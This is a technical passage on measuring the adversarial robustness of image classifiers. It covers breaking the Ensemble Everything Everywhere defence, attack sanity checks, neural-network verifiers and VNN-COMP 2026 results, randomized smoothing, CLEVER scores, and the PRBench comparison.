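Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposed a defence that appeared to be an exception. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), they claimed 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. The defence didn't need adversarial training, though they reported higher accuracy with it. It also ran the network only once per image, while randomized smoothing may need a thousand runs.

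The defence makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise to each, and feeds them all into one network. Small classifiers attached to intermediate layers each give a score for every class. A rule called CrossMax combines these scores:

1. For each layer, subtract its highest score, so that its preferred class has a score of zero.
2. For each class, subtract the highest remaining score that any layer gives it.
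3. For each class, return the third-highest of the resulting scores across the layers.

The idea is that an attacker who changes the scores of one or two layers shouldn't be able to change the answer.

Evidence besides the AutoAttack results supported the defence. An attack with no size limit, started from a blank image and aimed at the class "cat", produced an image with cat-like features. Adversarially trained networks often behave this way, and the result suggested that gradients could get through the defence.

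Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its released code. They plotted the loss on a two-dimensional slice around an image, with one axis towards an adversarial example and the other in a random direction. The surface was covered in spikes. Fixing the random choices made it much smoother, and averaging over them removed most of the large spikes, so the randomness caused much of the roughness.

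CrossMax was the other obstacle. By definition, each class's output depends on the scores of at most two layers, and a small step can change which two. The gradient at any one point therefore leaves out most of the ensemble. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and tested the resulting images on the original defence. The accuracy figures come from 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.

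| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Auto-PGD, with similar changes | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Better of the two tuned attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

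Ordinary PGD already beat AutoAttack, probably because its many steps partly averaged out the randomness. The tuning included a margin-based loss and up to 100 gradients per step. The Auto-PGD version started with perturbations up to three times the permitted size, then reduced the limit to the permitted size for the last 40% of the steps. This is valid because only the final image has to be inside the ball.

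With 100 images, a true accuracy of 11% could easily be measured as 6% or 18%, so the gaps between the tuned attacks mean little. The drop from 61.8% is far too large to be chance. But the result applies only to the version in the released code. Zhang and colleagues couldn't attack the larger and adversarially trained models behind the highest reported figures, because those hadn't been released.

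The first version of the re-evaluation also had a serious mistake. It ran several attack stages in a row and measured each stage's perturbation from the end of the previous stage instead of from the clean image, so some perturbations were ten times larger than the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's authors, found the bug. The corrected PGD attack saves its final images to disk, and a separate script loads them, measures them against the originals and runs the original defence on them. Any evaluator can do the same with very little extra work.

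Much of the defence recombined older ideas. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already found that combinations of weak defences were hardly more resistant than their components. ME-Net had also produced interpretable gradients while offering little robustness. Adversarially trained models often have interpretable gradients, but so can models that are easy to attack.

### The checks, in the order to run them

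Most of the standard checks compare two results when we know in advance which should be higher. If they come out in the wrong order, the problem is in the attack. Carlini and colleagues, who compiled the best-known list of these checks, warn that some useless defences would pass every check and that some of the strongest defences fail a few.

The first check is to enlarge the ball until accuracy reaches zero. A larger ball contains the smaller one, so accuracy should never rise as the ball grows. At an L-infinity radius of 0.5, with pixels between 0 and 1, an attacker can turn any image solid grey. A model that makes no random choices gives all grey images the same label, so on ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. The paper on the error-correcting-codes defence cited its falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, but the curve ended at that radius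 with accuracy of nearly 40%, well above the 10% limit.

If measured accuracy stays above the highest possible level, the attack is broken, and its figures at smaller radii are unreliable too. On the two-input network, PGD from $(0,0)$ fails this check because it never moves, however large the square is. Passing the check is weaker evidence about the attack's strength, since the attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere succeeded with no size limit but missed most of the failures at 8/255.

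The next check is to double the number of steps, vary the step size and add random starts. If accuracy drops, the earlier attack hadn't converged. A clear example is the diverse ensemble in Tramèr and colleagues' study, which was originally evaluated with a ten-step attack.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
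| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several runs of that attack | 0% |

Increasing the number of steps beyond 250 made no difference, so a tester who looked only at the number of steps would have stopped at 10%. The attack that fully succeeded starts from a misclassified image far from the clean one and moves along the decision boundary towards it, while PGD starts near the clean image and moves outwards.

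The loss should also rise over most of the steps, and many small steps should do at least as well as one large step. If a single-step attack does better, the multi-step attack is probably stuck.

Restarts can reveal that an attack is too weak without making it strong enough. Croce and colleagues measured the L2 robustness of an MNIST network on 500 images. The network came from a public challenge based on Mądry and colleagues' work and had been trained against L-infinity changes. The last column shows the results of Croce and colleagues' own attack, which searches one linear region at a time.

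| L2 radius | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini–Wagner | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 53.8% | 0.4% |
| 3.0 | 65.8% | 6.4% | 46.8% | 0% |

At radius 2.0, going from one start to 10,000 lowers accuracy by almost 28 points. Such a large drop is a clear sign that PGD is working poorly, and the measured accuracy is still 50 points too high. The right response is to change the attack rather than keep adding starts. The table shows that a good attack for one norm can be a poor one for another. It doesn't refute the network's training method, because nobody had claimed that the network was robust in L2 distance.

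The next check is to run attacks that don't use the model's gradients. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so white-box attacks should succeed more often. The quickest check is a transfer attack, in which the tester makes adversarial images for a similar model and tries them on the defended one. Against thermometer encoding, images made for another network left 67% accuracy. The white-box attack in the paper that proposed the defense left 80%, which was enough to prove that this attack was too weak.

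Tramèr and colleagues warn that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they rarely disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. Attacks that query the model directly, such as Square Attack, are a stronger check. Carlini and colleagues recommend including at least one attack that uses only the model's predicted label. Such attacks may need more than 100,000 queries per image, but they are harder for a defence to disrupt by accident. The tester should compare results image by image, since a black-box attack may do worse overall and still succeed on images where the gradient attack failed.

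Random sampling is the simplest check. Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand draws on about a hundred images, starting far from the clean image and moving closer after each error. If a random draw causes an error on an image where the attack found none, the attack needs improving. Finding no errors is little evidence that the attack was strong enough when each image has thousands of input values.

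If any check fails, the evaluator can remove the defence one part at a time. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking a version that keeps the supporting changes but omits the parts meant to provide security. If the attack fails on that version too, the supporting changes are probably blocking it. The same procedure can show that some robustness is real. When Tramèr and colleagues stripped ME-Net down to its basic classifier, they still couldn't get accuracy below 10%, although nobody had trained that classifier on adversarial images. Training on masked and reconstructed images had apparently made it slightly robust.

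### Planting a failure the attack should find

None of these checks shows how many failures an attack misses, because nobody knows where the failures are. Zhang and colleagues describe a solution that Zimmermann and colleagues proposed in 2022. The tester replaces the trained model's last layer with a new two-class layer and keeps the rest of the model. The new layer is trained so that every test input has a nearby input that gets the other label and that random search doesn't easily find. Since every test input is then certain to have a failure nearby, the original attack should find one each time, and any miss is a fault in the attack.

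The original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere passed this test on only 60% of inputs. Its authors could have run it before publishing.

Planted failures may be easier to find than real ones. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' attacks lowered accuracy by 78 points, from 88.9% to 10.9%. AutoAttack had lowered it by 27 points, about a third as much, and the share was similar on CIFAR-100. An evaluator therefore can't use a 60% pass rate to scale up the number of failures found and estimate the true number. If the pass rate is low, the evaluator should discard the result and build a better attack, while a high pass rate removes one reason to doubt the result.

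### Models that make random choices

With a randomised model, the tester has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Suppose a perturbed image causes an error 80% of the time. Averaging over many tries gives the attack a success rate of 80%. Requiring an error on every one of ten tries lowers the rate to 11%, and requiring at least one error in ten raises it to almost 100%. The right rule depends on the threat model. One error is enough if the attacker can submit the image repeatedly, but an attacker with a single try needs an image that causes errors reliably.

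Athalye and colleagues sometimes used the strictest rule to make their case as hard as possible to prove. Even under that rule, the defence that randomly resizes and pads the image had 0% accuracy. The paper that proposed this defence had tested an attack on a small fixed set of random patterns and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible.

Some randomised models will misclassify an unchanged image if it is submitted enough times. Tramèr and colleagues found that random perturbations with many restarts brought one MNIST defence below 50% accuracy. The perturbations were almost irrelevant, because the model misclassified unchanged test images 5% to 10% of the time and repeated submission was enough. If each submission has a 5% chance of an error, 45 submissions have a 90% chance of producing at least one. A tester should therefore submit the clean image as many times as the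 perturbed one and compare the error rates. Zhang and colleagues also attacked images that the model had misclassified on its first run, since it might classify them correctly on the next.

The attacker first fixes the random choices. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't the problem. Once it works, the attacker restores the randomness and averages the gradients at every step. Mixup inference instead averaged the perturbations from several separate failed attacks, which is much less effective because each of those attacks followed unreliable gradients from the start.

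The number of gradients to average depends on the defence. Ten were enough for a defence that randomly switches off activations, and Tramèr and colleagues used 40 for ME-Net. For Ensemble Everything Everywhere, Zhang and colleagues saw no consistent improvement beyond 100. At 100 gradients per step, a 400-step attack requires 40,000 gradient computations per image. A tester can choose this number the same way as the number of steps, by increasing it until the result stops changing.

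Black-box checks are less useful for randomised models. Carlini and colleagues note that these were the most common kind of model to defeat the gradient-free attacks available in 2019. If a gradient-free attack does worse than the gradient attack on one, both may be failing.

### How far the result depends on the tester

Adaptive attacks are an imperfect measure of robustness because the results depend partly on the attacker's skill. Two teams can attack the same model and report very different figures, and a model can look more robust than another because a less skilled team attacked it. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied, and they concluded in 2020, before AI coding agents, that adaptive attacks couldn't be automated.

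AutoAttack gives nearly the same result whoever runs it, which makes it useful for comparing similar models. But it overestimated the robustness of Ensemble Everything Everywhere on CIFAR-10 by 51 points. The apparent gains from MeanSparse also disappeared under an attack adapted to the method. Designers of defences know about AutoAttack and can, even unintentionally, keep adjusting a design until it scores well.

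A weak tester can only leave the bound too high, because anyone can verify an adversarial image, whoever found it. The figure to use for a model is therefore the lowest one that anyone has verified, which requires the authors to release the model and code. Carlini and colleagues mention that rebuilding the defences for the 2018 re-evaluation took five times as long as attacking them.

Breaking a defence may also take less skill than it seems. Both Tramèr and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues broke their targets with known techniques, and Zhang and colleagues describe the work as mainly a matter of applying these rigorously until the defence breaks or the options run out. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. One of the original attacks combined four separate losses, one of which probably dominated the others.

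Tramèr and colleagues stopped attacking the detector-based classifier at 37% accuracy, though they had no proof that a better attack didn't exist. They gave several reasons. The defence was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking, and its detectors produced recognisable images of each class. Their attack was also simple, and doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. Recognisable images are weak evidence after Ensemble Everything Everywhere, but the other reasons are sound. Reporting such reasons, along with the attacks that failed, helps the next tester decide what to try first.

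## Proving that no failure exists in the ball

Tramèr and colleagues could not rule out a better attack on the detector-based classifier without a proof. A verifier searches for a proof by computing bounds on the network's scores that hold everywhere in the ball. The two-input network with $c = 3$ is a good test case because its minimum margin over the square is 1, so a proof exists, but simple verifiers don't find it.

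### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation is the cheapest incomplete verifier, according to De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. It works through the network layer by layer and keeps only the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. In the small network both inputs run from −1 to 1, so $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ each run from −2 to 2. After ReLU, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 2, and the margin is at least

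$$3 - 2 - 2 = -1.$$

The bound is negative, so the verifier returns "unknown". The bound is too low because the method treats the two units as independent. Within the square, $h_1$ reaches 2 only at $(1, 1)$, and $h_2$ only at $(1, -1)$. Both equal 2 only at $(2, 0)$, which is outside the square. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the general remedy, in which the verifier checks whether a supposed counterexample is real and, if it isn't, refines its approximation of the network and tries again.

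One refinement is to cut the ball into pieces and bound each piece separately. Cutting the square in half at $x_2 = 0$ raises the bound to 0, which still isn't positive. Cutting it into four horizontal strips of height 0.5 gives a bound of 0.5 in every strip, which proves that the square contains no failure. This works well when there are few inputs, but for a CIFAR-10 image, halving the range of every input just once would produce $2^{3072}$ pieces.

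### Splitting on the hidden units

A complete verifier for ReLU networks usually splits on the hidden units instead. If it fixes which units are active, the margin becomes a linear function of the inputs, and its minimum over a square is easy to compute.

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Margin | Lower bound over the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | $3 - 2x_1$ | 1 |
| active | inactive | $3 - x_1 - x_2$ | 1 |
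| inactive | active | $3 - x_1 + x_2$ | 1 |
| inactive | inactive | 3 | 3 |

Every input in the square falls under one of these cases, so the margin is at least 1 everywhere. It equals 1 at $(1, 0)$, so the bound is exact. With $c = 1.9$, the same procedure finds a margin of −0.1 at $(1, 0)$ and returns that point as a counterexample.

Two units give four cases, but $n$ units can give $2^n$. Practical verifiers therefore try to deal with many cases at once by using linear bounds. For a unit whose input $z$ lies between −2 and 2, the straight line through the two ends of the ReLU curve is never below it:

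$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{z}{2} + 1.$$

Applying this to both units gives

$$h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel because the lines record how each unit depends on the inputs, which intervals do not. The lower bound on the margin rises from −1 to 0, which is just short of what a proof requires. The verifier that Wong and Kolter published in 2018 also uses linear bounds.

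Branch-and-bound computes a linear bound, stops if the bound is positive, and otherwise splits on one unit and repeats the calculation for each case.

| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| no split | 0 | split on $h_1$ |
| $h_1$ inactive | 1 | proved |
| $h_1$ active | 0 | split on $h_2$ |
| $h_1$ active, $h_2$ active | 1 | proved |
| $h_1$ active, $h_2$ inactive | 1 | proved |

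When $h_1$ is inactive, the linear bound covers both states of $h_2$, so the proof needs three final cases instead of four. On a large network, cutting cases this way can determine whether the run finishes. A unit also needs no split if its input can't change sign within the ball.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, is a branch-and-bound program that runs on graphics processors. It also uses lines below the ReLU curve for units that raise the margin. When a unit's input can have either sign, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 works. The α part adjusts these slopes to raise the final bound. The β part includes the conditions that each split adds, such as $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ when $h_1$ is active, in the bound calculation.

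Mixed-integer programming gives the same problem to a general-purpose solver. Each ReLU unit gets a switch $a$ that must be 0 or 1. For the units in the small network the constraints are

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le 2a, \qquad h \le z + 2(1 - a).$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $h = z$, and setting $a = 0$ forces $h = 0$. The solver first lets $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which again gives the bound of 0, and then branches on the switches. α,β-CROWN uses this method on smaller networks, replacing the 2s with its own linear bounds to keep the constraints tight.

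### Why no verifier is fast on every network

A 3-SAT problem asks for true-or-false values that satisfy every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A or B or not C". No known method solves every such problem quickly. A small ReLU network can encode a 3-SAT problem by treating each variable as an input between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning true. The example condition fails only when A and B are 0 and C is 1, and the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(C - A - B)$ equals 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. One output adds up these units across all the conditions, and a second output is positive if any input is not 0 or 1. An input that makes both outputs zero is a solution to the 3-SAT problem, and every solution gives such an input, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

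This is a statement about the worst case. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, includes 100 networks built in a similar way, with up to 100 variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the thirteen tools solved all of them in 2026. Tools have also improved considerably on practical problems. ACAS Xu is a set of 186 tests on small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Some of these tests originally took days or never finished, but three tools now solve all of them within a limit of just under two minutes per test.

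The difficulty of a proof also depends on how the network is written. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units whose inputs can change sign. On a benchmark that mixes original and rewritten networks, two tools solved all 120 tests, and the tool ranked third overall solved 94.

### Timeouts

In practice, any complete verifier needs a time limit, and certified accuracy counts a timeout as "not certified". If the verifier found counterexamples for all the remaining correctly classified images, adding the timeouts to the certified share gives an upper limit on robust accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list results from α,β-CROWN on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, with an L-infinity ball and a limit of 1,000 seconds. The last column shows the certified share plus timeouts.

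| Radius and network | No attack | Certified | Timed out | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| 8/255, standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| 8/255, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |

At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but it may still be the more robust of the two networks. At 8/255, by contrast, the verifier settled nearly every image. A published certified accuracy should therefore come with the time limit, the hardware and the number of timeouts.

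A longer time limit can only raise the certified figure, but the gain may not be worth the computation. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10, and their comparison of training methods gave the same result. The total time fell from 1,311 hours to 208 for one method and from 1,585 to 227 for another. They describe the saving as more than an order of magnitude, but these totals fell by factors of about six and seven.

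### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP gives each tool 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for a timeout. A wrong answer costs 150 points, as much as fifteen correct answers earn. The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool on it scores 100. Eleven teams entered thirteen tools in 2026, and the main track had 24 benchmarks, for a maximum score of 2,400. These were the top five tools:

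| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |

Vibecheck's developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning they produced it by instructing an AI system. It came close to winning, and the organisers found no wrong answers from it.

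The last column counts only detected errors. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported failure only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. This could have happened on a benchmark of small vision transformers, which apply the architecture behind language models to images. The tool ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 tests, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's creators had removed most images that an attack could break, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its 200 proofs may be genuine, but the competition provides little evidence either way.

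Testers can also check verifiers by planting failures, as they do with attacks. The SoundnessBench benchmark contains networks with planted counterexamples that PGD rarely finds. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on it. α,β-CROWN gave only one wrong answer in the whole competition, also on SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed.

A counterexample is easy to check, but accepting a "proved" result usually means trusting a large program. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is therefore to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

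### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255

Networks trained in the ordinary way, or on PGD examples, are usually too hard to verify at this radius. Researchers therefore use certified training, which puts a verifier's bound into the training loss. For the small network, the loss would use the interval bound of −1 in place of the true margin, and training would change the weights until the bound became positive. Many methods mix this loss with an ordinary adversarial one. Although interval bounds are the loosest, they work best for training, apparently because they give a smoother loss that is easier to optimise.

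De Palma compared two networks with the same architecture. The "teacher" had only adversarial training. The "student" had certified training and was also trained to match the teacher's internal features.

| At 8/255 | No attack | After AutoAttack | Certified, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The verifier had up to 600 seconds per image but could not prove any of the teacher's predictions robust. The teacher may still be the more robust network, because its robust accuracy could be anywhere up to 41.62%, while the student's is known to within about a point. The comparison is approximate because the columns cover different images. In the same results, a student trained on another dataset has a certified accuracy of 32.6% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 32.30%. Certified accuracy could not be the higher of the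 two if both were measured on the same images.

ReLU networks with certified training reach about 35% at 8/255, and Kaulen and colleagues find that progress at this radius has stalled. Plain interval training, which dates from 2018, is still among the best methods when well tuned. They also point out that researchers commonly tune on the test set. Every method did worse when Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, so the published figures are somewhat too high.

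De Palma notes that Lipschitz networks do better at this radius and names SortNet as the best of them. A Lipschitz network is designed to limit how fast its scores can change, so it needs no search for a proof. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that SortNet can exactly reproduce an earlier design, the L-infinity-distance net. Each unit in that net outputs the L-infinity distance between the previous layer's values and a list of learned weights, plus a constant. If no input value changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no unit's output in any layer can change by more than $\varepsilon$. The gap between two scores then changes by at most $2\varepsilon$, so a margin above 16/255 proves robustness at 8/255, and checking it takes a single run of the network. SortNet's certified accuracy is about 40%, and extra generated training images have raised it slightly.

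The best accuracy under attack on RobustBench is 73.71%, so the best published upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy are more than 30 points apart, but they belong to different networks. The RobustBench leader classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly, while the certified ReLU network in the competition classifies 57.19% correctly, which is the most its certified accuracy could be. Much of the gap is therefore accuracy lost in making networks provable, and the rest may be failures that attacks have not yet found in the RobustBench leader.

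### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an input, avoids analysing the network at all. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved how far an attacker would have to move the input to change this vote. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the original network, called the base model, chooses the top class with probability at least $\underline{p} > \tfrac{1}{2}$, the vote is the same everywhere within an L2 distance of

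$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\underline{p} = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.326$, or 1.16. On a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one value from 0 to 1, or all 3,072 values by about 5/255 each, and stay within that radius.

When an attacker moves the input by a distance $d$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The top class loses the most votes if its region ends at a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and even then it keeps a share of

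$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, the share starts at 99% and is still at least 63% after a move of length 1. It can't fall to 50% until the distance reaches 1.16. The same formula gives a linear model's distance to its nearest error from its error rate in noise. For other base models the formula's result was only a guess, but for the vote it is a proven minimum distance.

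The certificate therefore covers the smoothed model, not the base model. Suppose a base model that takes two numbers as input is wrong within 0.05 of the point $(0.1, 0)$ and right everywhere else. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ around the clean input $(0, 0)$ lands in this region about 0.5% of the time, so the vote has a certified radius of 1.29, but the base model has a failure 0.05 from the same input. An operator who certifies the vote and then runs the base model once per input has no guarantee.

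To estimate $\underline{p}$, Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance that each certificate is wrong. If 99,100 copies get the same label, the exact binomial lower bound is just over 0.99. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to $3.8\sigma$. Certifying larger distances takes many more draws or more noise, and more noise makes the base model less accurate. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5.

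Smoothing and a failure-probability estimate can use the same count of failures among noisy copies. If 1% of the copies fail, an evaluator who samples the base model reports a failure probability of about 1%, which does not show how close the nearest failure is. Smoothing uses the count to guarantee that no change within 1.16 causes a failure, but only for a model that takes the vote over noisy copies each time it runs.

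Randomized smoothing suits L2 distance much better than L-infinity. The corners of the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image are 1.74 away from the image in L2 distance. To cover them with noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, the base model would have to give the same answer on 99.975% of noisy copies.

### Exact distances and CLEVER scores

A complete verifier can also be used to measure an attack's error. A mixed-integer solver can find the smallest distance to an input whose margin is zero or below, instead of minimising the margin in a fixed ball. If an attack that looks for the nearest failure finds a larger distance, the difference is its error. On the two-input network with $c = 1.9$, the exact L2 distance is 0.95. PGD runs that get stuck on the diagonal reach a failure only when the radius is at least 1.34, so an evaluator who relied on them would overestimate the distance by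 41%.

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compared standard attacks with the exact mixed-integer verifier MIPVerify on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The smallest distance found by a pool of attacks was usually close to the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. This suggests that strong attacks estimate robustness well on small, ordinary networks, but it is much weaker evidence for large networks, where exact solvers don't finish, and for defences that mask gradients.

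CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates a lower bound on the distance to the nearest failure but doesn't prove it. If the margin at the clean input is $m$ and the margin's gradient is never longer than $G$ in the ball, the margin can't reach zero within a distance of $m/G$. CLEVER estimates $G$ by measuring the gradient at random points, keeping the largest value from each batch, and fitting a statistical distribution to these maxima to predict the overall maximum. On the two-input network, the gradient reaches its maximum length of 2 over a quarter of the square, so random points find it easily, and $1.9/2$ gives the correct distance of 0.95. In a larger network, the samples may miss a small steep region. The estimate of $G$ is then too low, and the estimated lower bound can exceed the true distance.

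Ian Goodfellow objected in 2018 that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate robustness. For example, the version of the small network that rounds its inputs to the nearest 0.1 has a gradient of zero at almost every point. CLEVER estimates $G$ as zero and reports the full radius of its search as safe, although 2.75% of uniform draws fail. Weng and colleagues responded with a version of CLEVER that uses BPDA, which replaces the rounding with a smooth function when computing gradients. This works only if the evaluator has noticed the masking and knows which part of the model causes it. A CLEVER score is therefore an estimate and does not count towards certified accuracy.

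### Rounding errors and the deployed system

Most verifiers model a network in exact arithmetic, but computers round. In single precision, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. A proof that the exact margin is positive may therefore not hold for the margin a computer calculates, and the verifier's own arithmetic can also have rounding errors. In 2020, Jia and Rinard exploited this to find adversarial images for inputs that a complete verifier had certified as robust, and to construct networks for which an incomplete verifier gave false results.

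Such errors matter most when the minimum margin is close to zero, which is why VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could submit a counterexample to it, and both would be counted as right. Now the input must satisfy the constraints exactly. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to penalise a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

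An evaluator can guard against ordinary rounding by requiring a proven margin well above zero, but this doesn't help if someone designs a network to exploit the rounding. In 2025 Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and behave differently in deployment than under test. Every verifier they tried was vulnerable. Their paper *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that bounding a network's exact output, even with carefully rounded intervals, doesn't bound what the deployed system computes. The risk is greatest when the person using the verifier didn't train the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies the problem for Lipschitz certificates, using image classifiers with eight to twelve hidden layers.

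Verifying the deployed system's computation is even harder, because the model may run at lower precision or on a different chip, and other software may resize or compress each image first. A proof covers these changes only if the verified model includes them.

### Network size

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of whether a proof is feasible. The largest network in the 2026 competition, VGG16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties on it. Those properties range from changes to a single pixel to small changes to all 150,528 input values. On the six much smaller networks used in the hardest certified-training tests, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60. The organisers chose those 60 partly because they were hard, but the comparison shows that feasibility depends heavily on the radius and on how many units can change sign.

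Other benchmarks include modern architectures only in reduced form. The vision transformers have two or three layers and classify about 60% of clean images correctly, and the tests use a radius of 1/255. An object-detection benchmark replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one. A proof about the reduced network doesn't apply to the full-sized one, which has to be verified separately or tested by attack.

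## When the measures rank models differently

An engineer choosing between trained networks can rank them by accuracy under attack or by probabilistic robustness. PRBench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, applies both measures to the same 229 networks. The ranking depends on the measure and on which images it includes.

### PRBench's method and results

PRBench covers seven image datasets, ten network architectures and thirteen training methods. These include ordinary training, methods that train on random noise, and six forms of adversarial training. A hybrid called AT-PR runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial image that lies furthest inside a region of errors, because random noise hits wide regions most often.

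For each test image, Zhang and colleagues draw 100 random perturbations from an L-infinity ball and record the share that the network classifies correctly. The radius ranges from 8/255, which their tables round to 0.03, to 0.12. They also attack every network with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack. The appendix gives a radius of 8/255 for adversarial training on most datasets but none for the test attacks. The attack radius is probably also 8/255, because the PGD-trained network's 46.34% accuracy under attack is close to the 44.04% accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network under AutoAttack at that radius.

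These results are for ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10. CVaR training focuses on the most damaging of 20 random perturbations. TRADES and KL-PGD are variants of adversarial training that choose perturbations by how much they change the network's output probabilities.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack | Noise, 0.03 | Noise, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
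| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 33.45% | 0% | 0% | 98.67% | 68.27% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 46.53% | 47.39% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 49.46% | 49.18% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 53.15% | 50.84% | 48.99% | 99.55% | 94.55% |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 48.43% | 47.06% | 44.77% | 99.63% | 94.72% |

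AutoAttack makes the ordinary network fail on every image, yet 97.64% of random perturbations at radius 0.03 cause no failure. The ordinary and PGD-trained networks differ by 46 points under AutoAttack but by only two under random noise at that radius. The two-point gap still matters if failures are serious, because the ordinary network's failure probability of 2.36% is about six times the PGD-trained network's 0.37%.

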